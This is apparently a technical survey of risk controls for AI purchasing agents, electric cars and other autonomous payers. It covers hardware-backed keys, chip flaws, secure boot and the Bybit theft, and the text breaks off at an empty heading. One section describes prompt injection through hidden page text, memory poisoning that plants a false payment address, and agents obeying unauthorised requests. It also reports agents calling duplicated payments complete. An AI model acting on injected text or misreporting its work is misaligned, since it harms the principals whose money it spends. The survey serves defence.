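# Risk controls for autonomous machine transactions: hardware-backed keys, scoped credentials, spending limits and revocation

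## How machines pay and how money is lost

An autonomous payer is a device or software agent that starts payments without a person approving each one. Examples are an electric car that pays for its own charging and a program built on a large language model (LLM) that reads a supplier's web page, picks a product and pays for it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such programs, defines them as software that holds assets or payment credentials and plans and executes transactions by itself, without human approval for each one. The principal is the person or organisation whose money the payer spends. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that the principal stays legally responsible, however many models, tools and wallet providers take part in the payment.

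Nobody reviews each payment, so the principal has to decide in advance how much can be lost. Risk controls are the technical means of limiting that loss: protected keys, credentials that work only for certain payments, spending limits, and ways to withdraw a payer's authority. The common measure for all of them is exposure, the most the principal can lose between the start of a failure and the moment someone stops it.

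A small firm might use a software agent to buy packaging, toner and spare parts from an account holding $50,000. The firm lets the agent pay only ten approved suppliers, with limits of $500 per payment and $2,000 per day. Without these controls, one bad payment could empty the account. If the limits hold, emptying it would take at least 25 days, and someone would probably notice before then.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and tokens

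Most machine payments use a pair of mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner gives to anyone who needs it. Software computes a digital signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that message. If someone changes the amount from $320 to $3,200, the check fails. The software usually signs a hash of the message, a short value that changes when any part of the message changes. Nobody can feasibly construct a second message with the same hash. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a particular party or contract.

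A valid signature proves only that someone used the key, so a payment can be validly signed even if the principal did not want it. Much of the trouble with autonomous payers comes from such payments.

"Token" has several meanings. A card token is a stand-in for a card number, which the card network or a payment processor can translate back and can restrict to one merchant or device. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, a token is a unit of value. A stablecoin is a blockchain token whose issuer aims to keep its price fixed, usually at one US dollar. (The fragments of text that an LLM processes are also called tokens, and have nothing to do with payment.)

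### Three payers

The car uses Plug & Charge, a feature based on the international standard ISO 15118. CharIN, an industry association for charging standards, describes it as automated communication and billing between car and station, with no card or app. The driver signs a contract with a mobility provider, a company that bills for charging at many operators' stations. Under CharIN's *Interoperability Guide* (2023), the provider generates a contract certificate bundle, which the car collects through a charging station or its manufacturer's servers. According to AMPECO, a vendor of charging software, EU rules have required ISO 15118 at newly installed public AC charging points since 8 January 2026.

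An AI agent with a tokenised card pays through the existing card system. The principal registers a card once, and the agent receives a token in place of the card number. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes one such arrangement, a Stripe and OpenAI standard for checkout messages between agent and merchant. A payment processor carries out the authorisation, the capture (collecting the approved amount) and any refund.

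The third payer is an AI agent with a stablecoin wallet, which is software that controls a blockchain address through a private key. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers wallets for agents in which the agent has no access to the shares of the key and the owner can set spending limits and lists of permitted addresses. Such an agent can request a web service and pay for it in the same exchange, for instance through x402, a protocol that attaches payments to web requests.

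### One payment from decision to record

Suppose the purchasing agent pays from a stablecoin wallet. The agent's software finds that packaging is running low and decides, on its own, to buy a $320 lot from an approved supplier. It then sends the wallet service a payment request with the payee and amount. At authorisation, the service checks the request against the firm's limits. If the request passes, the transfer is signed with the wallet's key. The blockchain network then settles the transfer by checking the signature and adding it to the ledger. Finally, the firm links the transfer to the order and delivery in its records.

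*Provable Authority* (2026) gives an example in which a company's agent pays a $3,800 invoice without unrestricted access to the bank account. The software that submits the payment logs authorisation, submission, acknowledgment, settlement and reconciliation as separate events. Separate entries are useful because a payment can be authorised but never settle, or settle without anyone matching it to an invoice.

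| Stage | Car at a charger | Agent with a tokenised card | Agent with a stablecoin wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Driver plugs in; car and charger select contract payment | Agent selects goods and merchant | Agent selects service and payee |
| Request | Car presents its contract certificate | Agent sends order and card token to the merchant | Agent sends payee and amount to the wallet |
| Authorisation | Charging operator's servers check the contract | Card issuer approves or declines | Wallet service or wallet rules check the limits |
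| Signature | Car's key signs | Token service typically adds a one-time code | Wallet's key signs |
| Settlement | Operator bills the provider, which bills the driver | Card network moves money between banks | Blockchain network adds the transfer |
| Record | Operator and provider keep the session data and invoice | Merchant, processor and issuer keep entries | Public ledger and the firm's own log |

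When a card or a car pays, it first provides cryptographic proof, and a company then decides whether to accept that proof. With a blockchain wallet, the signature is the last step before the money moves, so any check has to happen before signing or be built into the blockchain's rules.

When a car pays for charging by contract, the operator approves the session before anyone knows the price. According to the documentation of EVerest, open-source software for chargers, the car and charger first set up an encrypted connection and then agree on payment by contract. The operator's servers then look up the contract identifier. ChargeHub (2025), a charging-services company, explains that they approve the session at once if the operator has a direct agreement with the driver's provider. The operator sends the provider what ChargeHub calls the "final invoice amount" only when the session ends.

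### Payments that can come back and payments that cannot

Settlement finality is the point after which nobody can undo a payment. Card payments reach it slowly. A merchant can release an approved amount before collecting it, or refund it later, and a cardholder can dispute a charge with the issuer, which may take the money back from the merchant's side. According to *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, many online shops also reserve stock when an order arrives and treat the order as fulfilled only when someone confirms shipment or pickup.

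A blockchain transfer has no such second step. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that a finalised transfer cannot be reversed without breaking the assumptions on which the ledger rests, whereas a mistake in an ordinary web request does little harm. An honest payee can send the money back, and the parties can agree beforehand to use escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until delivery, but neither helps after a direct transfer to a thief. A principal who discovers a bad card payment the next morning can still act on it, while one who paid in stablecoin can only prevent the next bad payment.

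### Five causes of loss

The simplest cause of loss is a stolen key. Algithami describes a blockchain private key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds it controls the money. A thief can sign transactions from another computer without using the purchasing agent, so limits written into the agent's program don't apply.

Altered software can misuse a key without stealing it. An agent gets prices and executes trades through outside programs called tools. Mao and colleagues describe compromised tools that give the agent false prices or carry out a different transaction from the one it requested. A car with altered firmware could likewise sign with its genuine contract key, and in both cases the signature would be valid.

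In prompt injection, the attacker leaves the agent's software intact and places text in something the agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. A product page might contain a hidden line that tells purchasing agents to send payment to a new account. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to the way an LLM receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whereas a database can keep the two apart. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the problem and should concentrate on limiting the damage.

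Test results support that advice, although they depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran seven AI agents on 1,024 web tasks. Fixed malicious texts succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text over up to 64 attempts, success rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application are a closer match to a payment. These succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5, but still reached 84% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used teams of cooperating AI agents to search for working texts and found the threat unresolved even for the most robust models.

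The effect can also outlast the visit to the malicious page. In one test in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a forged customer question-and-answer block caused a shopping agent to save a false payment address in its memory for later orders.

Open requests from people without authority may be a bigger problem than hidden text. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models in a simulated set of apps. In the runs that combined all the hazards, agents followed planted instructions they had read 19.5% of the time, and open requests from a person with no authority over the task 46.2% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of tasks in a clean setting, 93.7% with planted text and 45.6% with an unauthorised request. For the purchasing agent, an email from a supposed colleague about new bank details therefore deserves at least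 as much concern as hidden text on a web page.

An approved but dishonest supplier can take $500 and send nothing, or send poor goods, even if the payment meets every rule. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that agents on one platform made more than $3 million in transactions with each other without escrow or any check on delivery. The figure is unaudited, comes from the proposers of a standard meant to fix the problem, and measures unprotected trade rather than losses.

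The last cause is honest error. Mao and colleagues mention mistakes in units and encoding, but the best-measured case is the repeated order, which can happen when an agent sends a payment, the connection times out, and the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and ticketing. When the first request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the leading models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing, the agent tried again, and both requests took effect in 56% of runs. The agent reported the task as complete in 90% of all runs with a duplicate.

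Better reasoning cannot solve the second case, because an agent cannot tell a lost request from a delayed one until the delayed one arrives. Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee a single execution unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. The service that receives the order can reduce duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the payer attaches to the order and repeats on every retry, and executing only one order per label. When Li gave every service this feature, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The 56% figure averages actions with and without such labels, since the billing service and one social platform already accepted them. For actions that accepted a label, the leading models produced a duplicate in only 1.5% of the runs in which a request took effect despite a timeout or error, so the average overstates the risk for a card processor that supports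 labels. Without this feature, a $400 order can be paid twice, for a total of $800, and the firm's $500 cap blocks neither payment.

### Least privilege, and why the limit belongs outside the payer

The usual safeguard against such different causes of loss is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Applying it doesn't depend on predicting what will go wrong. The purchasing agent only needs to pay modest sums to ten suppliers, so giving it access to the whole $50,000 adds risk without any benefit. However, limits that are too tight block legitimate orders, and a payment to an eleventh supplier will have to wait for a person to approve it.

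Writing the limits into the agent's instructions is not enough. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar problem in computer memory, where a hardware register confines each program to its own region. Only a separate supervisor program may change the register, because a program that could change it could escape its region. A spending cap likewise has to be enforced outside the agent. If the agent enforces its own cap, injected text, altered software or a plain mistake can disable both the agent's judgement and the cap meant to back it up. A thief who has the key can also bypass the cap by spending without going through the agent.

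*APort Vault* (2026) describes two ways to stop a transfer. The model can decline to request it, or a control between the model and the payment tool can block it. The second is an enforcement point, where a payment goes through or stops. Gong recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the agent's software misbehaves.

It is hard to keep spending controls out of the paying agent's reach. Circle requires an emailed one-time code to change a wallet's spending limits, and it warns owners not to give an agent unrestricted access to that email account, because anyone who reads the code can log in and rewrite the policy. The facts that the enforcement point checks must also come from outside the agent. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment service that reads the price only from the authenticated checkout, so it rejects a signed $200 checkout that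 arrives with a separate claim of $1.

A limit enforced outside the agent still cannot block a bad purchase that fits the rules. If injected text makes the agent order $450 of unneeded toner from an approved supplier, the payment goes through. None of the controls below governs how the agent decides what to buy; secure boot and signed firmware can only ensure that the intended software makes that decision.

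| Control | Stage where it acts | What it does there |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-backed keys | Signature | Keep the private key inside a chip or service that does not release it |
| Secure boot, signed firmware, attestation | Before the decision; authorisation | Admit only approved software and give others evidence of it |
| Scoped credentials | Authorisation | Restrict payee, amount, time and purpose |
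| Signed payment mandates | Authorisation | Let the payee or processor compare the purchase with what the principal signed |
| Wallet permissions | Signature or settlement | Refuse transfers outside the wallet's rules |
| Spending limits | Authorisation | Refuse payments above a cap |
| Policy engines and human approval | Authorisation | Check each request against fixed rules and send exceptions to a person |
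| Audit trails | Record | Preserve evidence for detection and disputes |
| Revocation | Authorisation of later payments | Withdraw the payer's authority before it expires |

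## Hardware-backed keys

Hardware backing makes it much harder for a thief to copy a purchasing agent's private key and use it elsewhere. A protected chip or service creates the key, keeps it inside and signs payments on request, so the payer's software never holds the key.

The hardware that holds the key depends on the payer. A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip used in bank cards, phones and USB security keys, and a carmaker can build one into a car. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip, or an isolated function of the processor, in most office computers. A hardware security module (HSM) is a larger device in a data centre, often rented from a cloud company. If the purchasing agent runs on an office PC, the TPM can hold its key. If it uses a hosted wallet, the wallet company may keep the key in an HSM.

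Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* describes what happened at Microsoft without this protection. Operational failures let a signing key leave its isolated environment, and an attack group known as Storm-0558 obtained it. The group used that single key to forge login tokens and break into customers' email accounts at scale.

### From creation to destruction

A security chip generates a random number from its own noise source, derives a key pair from it and releases only the public key. The private key never enters the computer's memory, so malware that later infects the computer cannot find it there.

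A bank or supplier that receives a public key cannot tell from the key itself whether a chip or an ordinary program made it. The chip therefore supplies an attestation, which is signed evidence of where the key is kept. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposed design for AI agents' credentials, sets out the usual order. The bank or supplier sends a fresh random value, the hardware creates the key pair, and the payer returns the public key with signed evidence tied to that value. The bank or supplier then traces the evidence back to the hardware manufacturer. Because the value is new each time, an attacker can't reuse old evidence.

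To get a payment signed, the agent's software typically computes the hash of the message and sends it to the chip, along with a password or PIN if the chip requires one. The chip returns the signature. A hash looks like a random number, so the chip cannot distinguish a $320 packaging order from a transfer of the whole $50,000.

When the firm retires the agent, the chip erases the private key. That prevents new signatures but does not undo old ones. It also leaves backups intact, which matters for HSMs because many let an operator export an encrypted copy of the key for a second HSM to load.

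Some devices include a counter in what they sign, which can reveal a copied key. The counter rises with every signature, and the verifier stores the last value. If someone copies the key when the agent's counter is at 118, the thief's first payment carries 119 and goes through. The real agent's next payment also carries 119, but the verifier now expects at least 120, so two copies of the key must exist. In Ganesan's design, the verifier then withdraws the credential. By then the thief has made at least one payment, and if the real agent stays idle, the verifier never detects the copy. The counter also can't detect someone who gets the genuine chip to sign, because the count then rises normally.

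### Two flaws that let keys out

A key is non-exportable if no command makes the chip output it in readable form, but someone may still be able to work it out. Researchers have shown this twice for chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer whose products are used in identity cards, security keys and computers.

The first flaw, ROCA, became public in 2017 and affected RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and its security depends on nobody being able to recover the primes from the product. To save time, Infineon's software built each prime *p* from a formula:

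*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed number (for a 2048-bit key, the product of the first 126 primes), and only *k* and *a* are random. That leaves far fewer possible primes than there should be. An attacker can guess part of the pattern and, if the guess is right, use Don Coppersmith's method to find the rest of the prime. The pattern also shows in the public key, so anyone can quickly check whether a key is weak.

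The researchers who discovered the flaw, most of them at Masaryk University in Brno, estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would cost $40–80 in rented computing and a 2048-bit key $20,000–40,000. The attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the device. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, the TPMs in many laptops and the YubiKey 4, a USB security key. At those prices, even the longer key would have been worth attacking if it alone controlled the firm's $50,000, but not if a separate service limited the agent to $2,000 a day and someone noticed the theft within a week.

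EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French security laboratory NinjaLab published in 2024, affected a different signature method, ECDSA. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number *n* and consists of two values, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the message and *d* is the private key, then *s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *n*, leaving out the modular arithmetic. Anyone who learns *n* for a single signature can therefore compute the key as *d* = (*s* × *n* − *h*) / *r*. The time Infineon's software took to divide by *n* varied slightly with the value of *n*. Roche detected this variation by measuring the chip's electromagnetic radiation while it signed.

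This attack required physical access to the device for some minutes, opening its case, and about €11,000 of equipment. It worked on YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7, and owners cannot update that firmware. Roche found the same weakness in Infineon TPMs. An attacker has to repeat the work for every device, so the threat is smaller for devices in a locked office than for those in an unattended car or vending machine.

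### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Both flaws got through certification. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists them among defects in modules with a US government certificate, along with a YubiKey flaw caused by the compulsory self-tests.

The certificate follows FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices or program libraries that hold keys and compute signatures. The current version, FIPS 140-3, is *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Accredited laboratories test a module in eleven areas, including its interfaces, user authentication, firmware, physical security, key management and self-tests. The module then receives one of four security levels. Levels 2 and above require hardware to resist or react to tampering.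 The main technical addition since the previous version covers non-invasive attacks, such as EUCLEAK, in which someone recovers a key by measuring a module's radiation, power use or timing. NIST warns that a conforming module can still be insecure.

A FIPS 140-3 certificate doesn't establish that a key is in hardware. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) has an active FIPS 140-3 entry for the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, at level 1, with physical and non-invasive security marked as not applicable. A firm that wants its agent's key in a chip has to look up the module type and level, because "FIPS 140-3 validated" on a product page can refer to software as well as hardware.

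Certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard were active until 21 September 2026, when NIST moved them to its historical list, according to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published that day. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* lets government agencies keep using modules with these certificates in existing systems. Private firms may also keep them, and the change in status did not weaken the chips, but a supplier's FIPS 140-2 certificate is outdated for a new system.

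Hardware support for post-quantum signatures is still limited. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) counted 854 records of FIPS 140-3 modules in December 2026. Only 14 cover ML-DSA, a signature method meant to withstand quantum computers, and six of those are hardware security modules (HSMs). That leaves few options for makers of cars and industrial machines, whose products may run for fifteen years or more.

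Certification also slows down repairs. According to Hurst, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, waited about 19 months between releasing the new methods and receiving its certificate. Unmitigated Risk's article found no recorded public update for 324 of 415 validated modules after their first validation, though some may have needed none. The article argues that attackers rarely break the mathematics. Instead, they attack the ageing code around it that reads commands and files, and certification tends to keep that code unchanged.

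### The contract key in an electric car

In Plug & Charge, the car's contract key does the job of a payment card. Ideally, the key would never leave its chip, but it often falls short of that. Under the 2014 edition of the protocol, ISO 15118-2, the mobility provider or a firm working for it creates the key pair, encrypts the private key for one particular car, and sends it with the contract certificate. The car decrypts it with another key that the manufacturer installed at the factory. The contract key has therefore existed on someone else's server, and the driver depends on that company to delete it. The 2014 edition also lets the carmaker decide how to store the key. The 2022 edition, ISO 15118-20, adds a way to encrypt the key for a TPM, so that within the car only the chip can read it, but the provider still creates the key.

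To start charging, the car sends the station its contract certificate and the certificates that link it to a root authority. The station replies with a random challenge. The car puts the challenge into an authorisation message and signs the message with the contract key, and the station checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. Before the contract lookup, the station or the operator's servers also check that the certificate leads back to a root they trust and is still valid.

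The signature shows that the holder of this contract's key is at the station now, because an old signature wouldn't match the new challenge. It doesn't cover the price or quantity of electricity. A station can request signed meter readings from the car during the session, but this is optional. Someone who extracted the key could charge another car at the driver's expense until the provider blocked the contract, and the key would not limit the bill.

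### Control of the host

An attacker often doesn't need to extract a hardware-backed key. The key's main limit is that whoever controls the host, the computer around the chip, can ask the chip to sign. Altered firmware in the car can do this, and malware on the office PC can submit its own payment with the agent's password. According to Ganesan, most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature.

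The chip still limits how long an attacker can use the key. An attacker who can sign only through the chip loses that ability once the firm disconnects the infected PC, whereas a copied key works for as long as verifiers accept it, even after the firm has thrown the PC away. On a stablecoin wallet without outside limits, however, one signature is enough to move $50,000, so cutting off the attacker's access sooner may not reduce the loss.

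Algithami describes a shift towards threshold and multi-party signing, which require several machines to cooperate so that no single stolen key is enough to move the money. In threshold signing, several parties hold shares of one key, and a set number of them must take part in each signature.

A toy example with small numbers shows why one share is useless. Let the key be 42, and hide it as the starting height of a line, 42 + 17*x*. Three parties receive the heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single share leaves the key open, whereas any two shares fix the line. From the first two, the key is 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. (Real systems use numbers of about 77 digits and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed maximum.)

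The parties can sign without doing that subtraction in one place. In Schnorr signatures, a common type, the part that depends on the key is *R* + *c* × 42, where *R* is a fresh random number and *c* depends on the message. The two parties pick their own random numbers, *R*₁ and *R*₂. The first sends *R*₁ + *c* × 2 × 59, and the second sends *R*₂ − *c* × 76. These add up to *R* + *c* × 42, with *R* = *R*₁ + *R*₂, so the signature is valid, and neither party has learned the other's share. If the parties also created their shares jointly, the complete key has never existed on any machine.

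A multi-signature wallet reaches a similar result with several complete keys. A program on the blockchain holds the money and releases it when enough of the keys have signed. Either way, a thief has to break into several places to steal the keys. But if all the signers depend on the same software to show them what they are signing, a thief may be able to get their signatures by compromising that software.

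### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost more than $1.4 billion this way on 21 February 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. The stolen funds included 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet that required three signatures, and its staff signed with hardware devices. They prepared and reviewed transfers on a website run by Safe{Wallet}, the wallet's supplier.

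The attackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus Group, first broke into Bybit's supplier, Safe{Wallet}. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* dates the break-in to 4 February, when one of its developers ran a malicious program on a work computer. A day later the attackers used the developer's open session to enter Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account. They eventually altered a script on the company's website so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.

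On 21 February, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from this wallet to another company wallet. When a signer approved it, the script saved a copy of the real transaction, sent a different one to the signing device, then restored the original on the page with the new signature attached, so the next signer also saw the intended transfer. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said the web address was right and the transfer on the page looked correct, but that he did not check the data on his Ledger signing device before signing.

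It's less certain what the devices displayed. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed it using other wallets. A device that could decode this type of message would have listed its fields, but the decisive part would have appeared as a long string of digits and letters. A simpler device would have shown even less. The operation type field had changed from 0 to 1, which a very attentive signer could have caught, although Bybit had itself signed a genuine type 1 operation on 14 January.

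They signed a transaction that had the form of a zero-token transfer but told the wallet to run the attackers' program as if it were part of the wallet. The wallet's first storage slot held the address of the code that decides who may withdraw money, and the program replaced that address with one belonging to the attackers. The blockchain accepted the change because the signatures were valid, which gave the attackers control of withdrawals. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) found that the attackers emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, which takes under three minutes at Ethereum's usual pace. The malicious script was gone from the website two minutes after the theft, according to Sikder's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (2025).

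The thieves did not need to extract a key. Bybit said two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a break-in at the exchange itself. More signers would not have helped if they all trusted the same page. Rivas and colleagues think an internal service that checked each transaction against fixed policies might have stopped the theft. They also suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers.

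Bybit's human signers could look at a screen before signing, although it was a poor check. An autonomous payer has no such check unless someone builds one in, so its chip will sign a false request that reaches it.

| Arrangement | To copy the signing power, an attacker must | To get one false payment signed, an attacker must |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a file | Read the file | Read the file, or control the payer's software |
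| Key in a chip | Exploit a flaw such as ROCA or EUCLEAK | Control the host |
| Threshold key, two of three shares | Steal two shares | Control two parties, or whatever tells them what to sign |
| Bybit's wallet, three signatures | Extract three keys | Control the web page that all signers used |

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Most AI agents still fit the first row of the table. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or access tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In a 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to help find them.

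The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, would give agents something like passkeys, the hardware-held key pairs that replace passwords on websites. Ordinary passkeys don't suit an agent because they require a human gesture each time. Under the proposal, the authenticator, a separate program that the agent can't access, has the hardware create a different key for every service. A person approves each new key once, by signing a statement of what the agent may do with it. When the agent requests an action, the authenticator checks the request against that statement and has the hardware sign only if the statement allows it. Actions listed as high-risk need fresh approval from a person.

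The agent also cannot choose which service a signature is for. The software that runs the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, much as a browser does for a passkey. If injected text directs the purchasing agent to a fake supplier's site, no key exists for that address, and a signature made for the real supplier fails there.

Services would receive a level from 0 to 3 showing how well a key is protected. At level 0 the key is stored in ordinary software, and at level 1 it is in a key store without separate hardware. Level 2 uses dedicated hardware such as a TPM but leaves the rest of the computer unprotected. Level 3 also isolates the agent's own code in an enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor. A supplier could require level 2 for any order without having to understand every manufacturer's evidence.

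Ganesan, the designer, has not built a full version, so there are no measurements. In an informal security analysis, Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents, including the 2025 package attack, and contained the other two.

The proposal assumes that the attacker has no administrator rights on the computer and does not physically attack the hardware, so it does not cover EUCLEAK. It also assumes that the company's login service is sound and that the person approving requests doesn't knowingly approve harmful ones. The assumption about administrator rights is probably the weakest for an office PC. The authenticator signs only for programs it started itself, but it checks this in software, and an intruder with administrator rights can defeat the check. In the purchasing agent's case, the intruder could get payments signed even though the key never left its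 chip.

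## Secure boot, signed firmware and attestation

A protected chip signs for whatever software controls the machine, so the principal also needs some assurance about that software. Secure boot prevents a machine from starting altered code. Attestation gives a bank, supplier or wallet service evidence of which code the machine started.

### The chain from boot ROM to application

When a machine starts, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a small, unchangeable program that the chipmaker builds into the silicon. The boot ROM has access to the manufacturer's public key, or a hash of it. It loads the next program, the bootloader, checks its signature against that key, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system can check the applications. An attacker who alters the operating system can't sign it again without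 the private key, so the bootloader won't run the altered version.

Because a carmaker chooses all the code in a car's charging controller, it can check every stage. An office PC has to run software from many companies, and UEFI Secure Boot, the PC version of the scheme, usually checks nothing after the operating system and its drivers. Malware could therefore replace the purchasing agent's program unless the firm allows only signed applications to run.

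PCs also rely on databases instead of a single key. One identifies boot software that may run, and another identifies software that may no longer run. A Key Exchange Key authorises changes to both. The Platform Key, which the PC's manufacturer should generate, authorises changes to the Key Exchange Key.

### Measured boot and sealed keys

Secure boot refuses altered code, whereas measured boot lets it run but records it. Before each program starts, the previous one computes its hash, called a measurement, and sends it to the computer's TPM. The TPM combines the measurements in a platform configuration register (PCR) by this rule:

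PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. Software can only add another measurement to the register, not write a value of its choice. The register returns to its starting value when the machine restarts.

The effect is visible with a toy hash function that squares its input and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, and the bootloader, operating system and agent program have the measurements 12, 34 and 56. Someone then alters the operating system, which changes its measurement to 35.

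| Program measured | Original software: input → register | Altered operating system: input → register |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 0012 → 47 | 0012 → 47 |
| Operating system | 4734 → 70 | 4735 → 33 |
| Agent program | 7056 → 43 | 3356 → 66 |

The altered system can't remove its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the system ran. Real registers usually hold 256 bits, so nobody can feasibly find an extra measurement that would turn 66 back into 43.

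The firm can seal the payment key to this value, so that the TPM uses the key only while the register contains 43. If malware has altered the operating system, the register contains 66 and the TPM will not sign, even if the malware has the agent's password.

A legitimate update changes the measurements too, and would lock the agent out of its key. Owners can avoid this by having the TPM accept any register value they have signed, and signing the new value before they install the update. The seal doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over a running program through a bug, because the measurements describe programs as they were when they started. The register still contains 43, and the TPM continues to sign.

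### A firmware update step by step

Attackers often prefer old firmware, because its flaws are public and the manufacturer's signature on it is still genuine. An update system therefore has to check the version as well as the signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has designed a format for this called SUIT. An update to the car's charging controller from version 7 to version 8 could go as follows:

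1. The carmaker publishes the firmware with a signed manifest. This short file gives the car model, the firmware's hash and size, the download address, and a sequence number that rises with every release.
2. The controller checks the manifest's signature against the carmaker's public key and confirms that the manifest is for this model.
3. It compares the sequence number with the one it has stored. With 7 in storage, it accepts 8 and refuses 6.
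4. It downloads the firmware into a spare part of its memory, leaves version 7 in place, and compares the hash with the manifest.
5. It restarts, and the bootloader checks the signature on version 8 before running it.
6. If version 8 works, the controller stores 8 as its new minimum. If version 8 fails to start, the bootloader returns to version 7.

The controller must raise the minimum version last. If it did so earlier and version 8 then failed, it would have no version it was allowed to run, and the car could not charge.

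SUIT's signature check doesn't help if a thief has the carmaker's signing key. Uptane, a standard for updating cars, reduces that danger with two servers. The first lists all genuine firmware and uses signing keys that the carmaker can keep offline. The second selects the version each car should get, so its keys must be online. A car's main controllers install firmware only if both servers have signed for it. A thief who takes over the second server can therefore send out only genuine firmware, though perhaps in incompatible combinations.

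### Valid signatures on unsafe code

Secure boot fails if the wrong people can sign. *PKfail* (2024), by the firmware security company Binarly, describes PCs whose manufacturers never replaced the test Platform Key from their firmware supplier's sample code. Some of the certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly found 22 such keys in almost 900 devices, in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024. More than 10% of the firmware images in its collection used one. The private half of one key, from the supplier American Megatrends, had appeared on a public website in a file with a four-character password. Anyone with that key and access to an affected PC can change Secure Boot's signature databases and run malicious code with Secure Boot switched on.

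The 10% figure covers all the test keys, but Binarly reported that the private half of only one had leaked, so the share of PCs a stranger could attack was probably smaller. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, advises owners to update their firmware and points them to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test keys.

Correctly signed software can also be vulnerable. BootHole, a flaw made public in 2020, let attackers run their own code through a settings file that GRUB, a common Linux bootloader, read without checking a signature. BlackLotus, malware on sale by late 2022, installed an old, vulnerable copy of the Windows boot manager. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022 but had not yet revoked the old version, so PCs still accepted it. According to Eclypsium, a security company, both discoveries led to additions to the database of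 software that secure boot blocks.

PCs can receive such entries only if their Key Exchange Key is up to date. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* lists expiry dates of 24 June 2026 for that key's 2011 certificate and 19 October for the certificate used to sign the Windows bootloader. Maldonado reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) that all four 2011 certificates had expired by 24 October.

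A PC without the 2023 replacements still starts and receives ordinary updates. However, Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) warns that such a PC can't receive fixes for the boot manager or new entries in the database of withdrawn software. A new bootkit like BlackLotus would therefore keep working on that PC even after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploits. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the procedure for installing the new certificates stays the same after the old ones expire, so a firm can still install them late. Some PCs first need a firmware update from their manufacturer, which may not exist for older models.

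### Remote attestation

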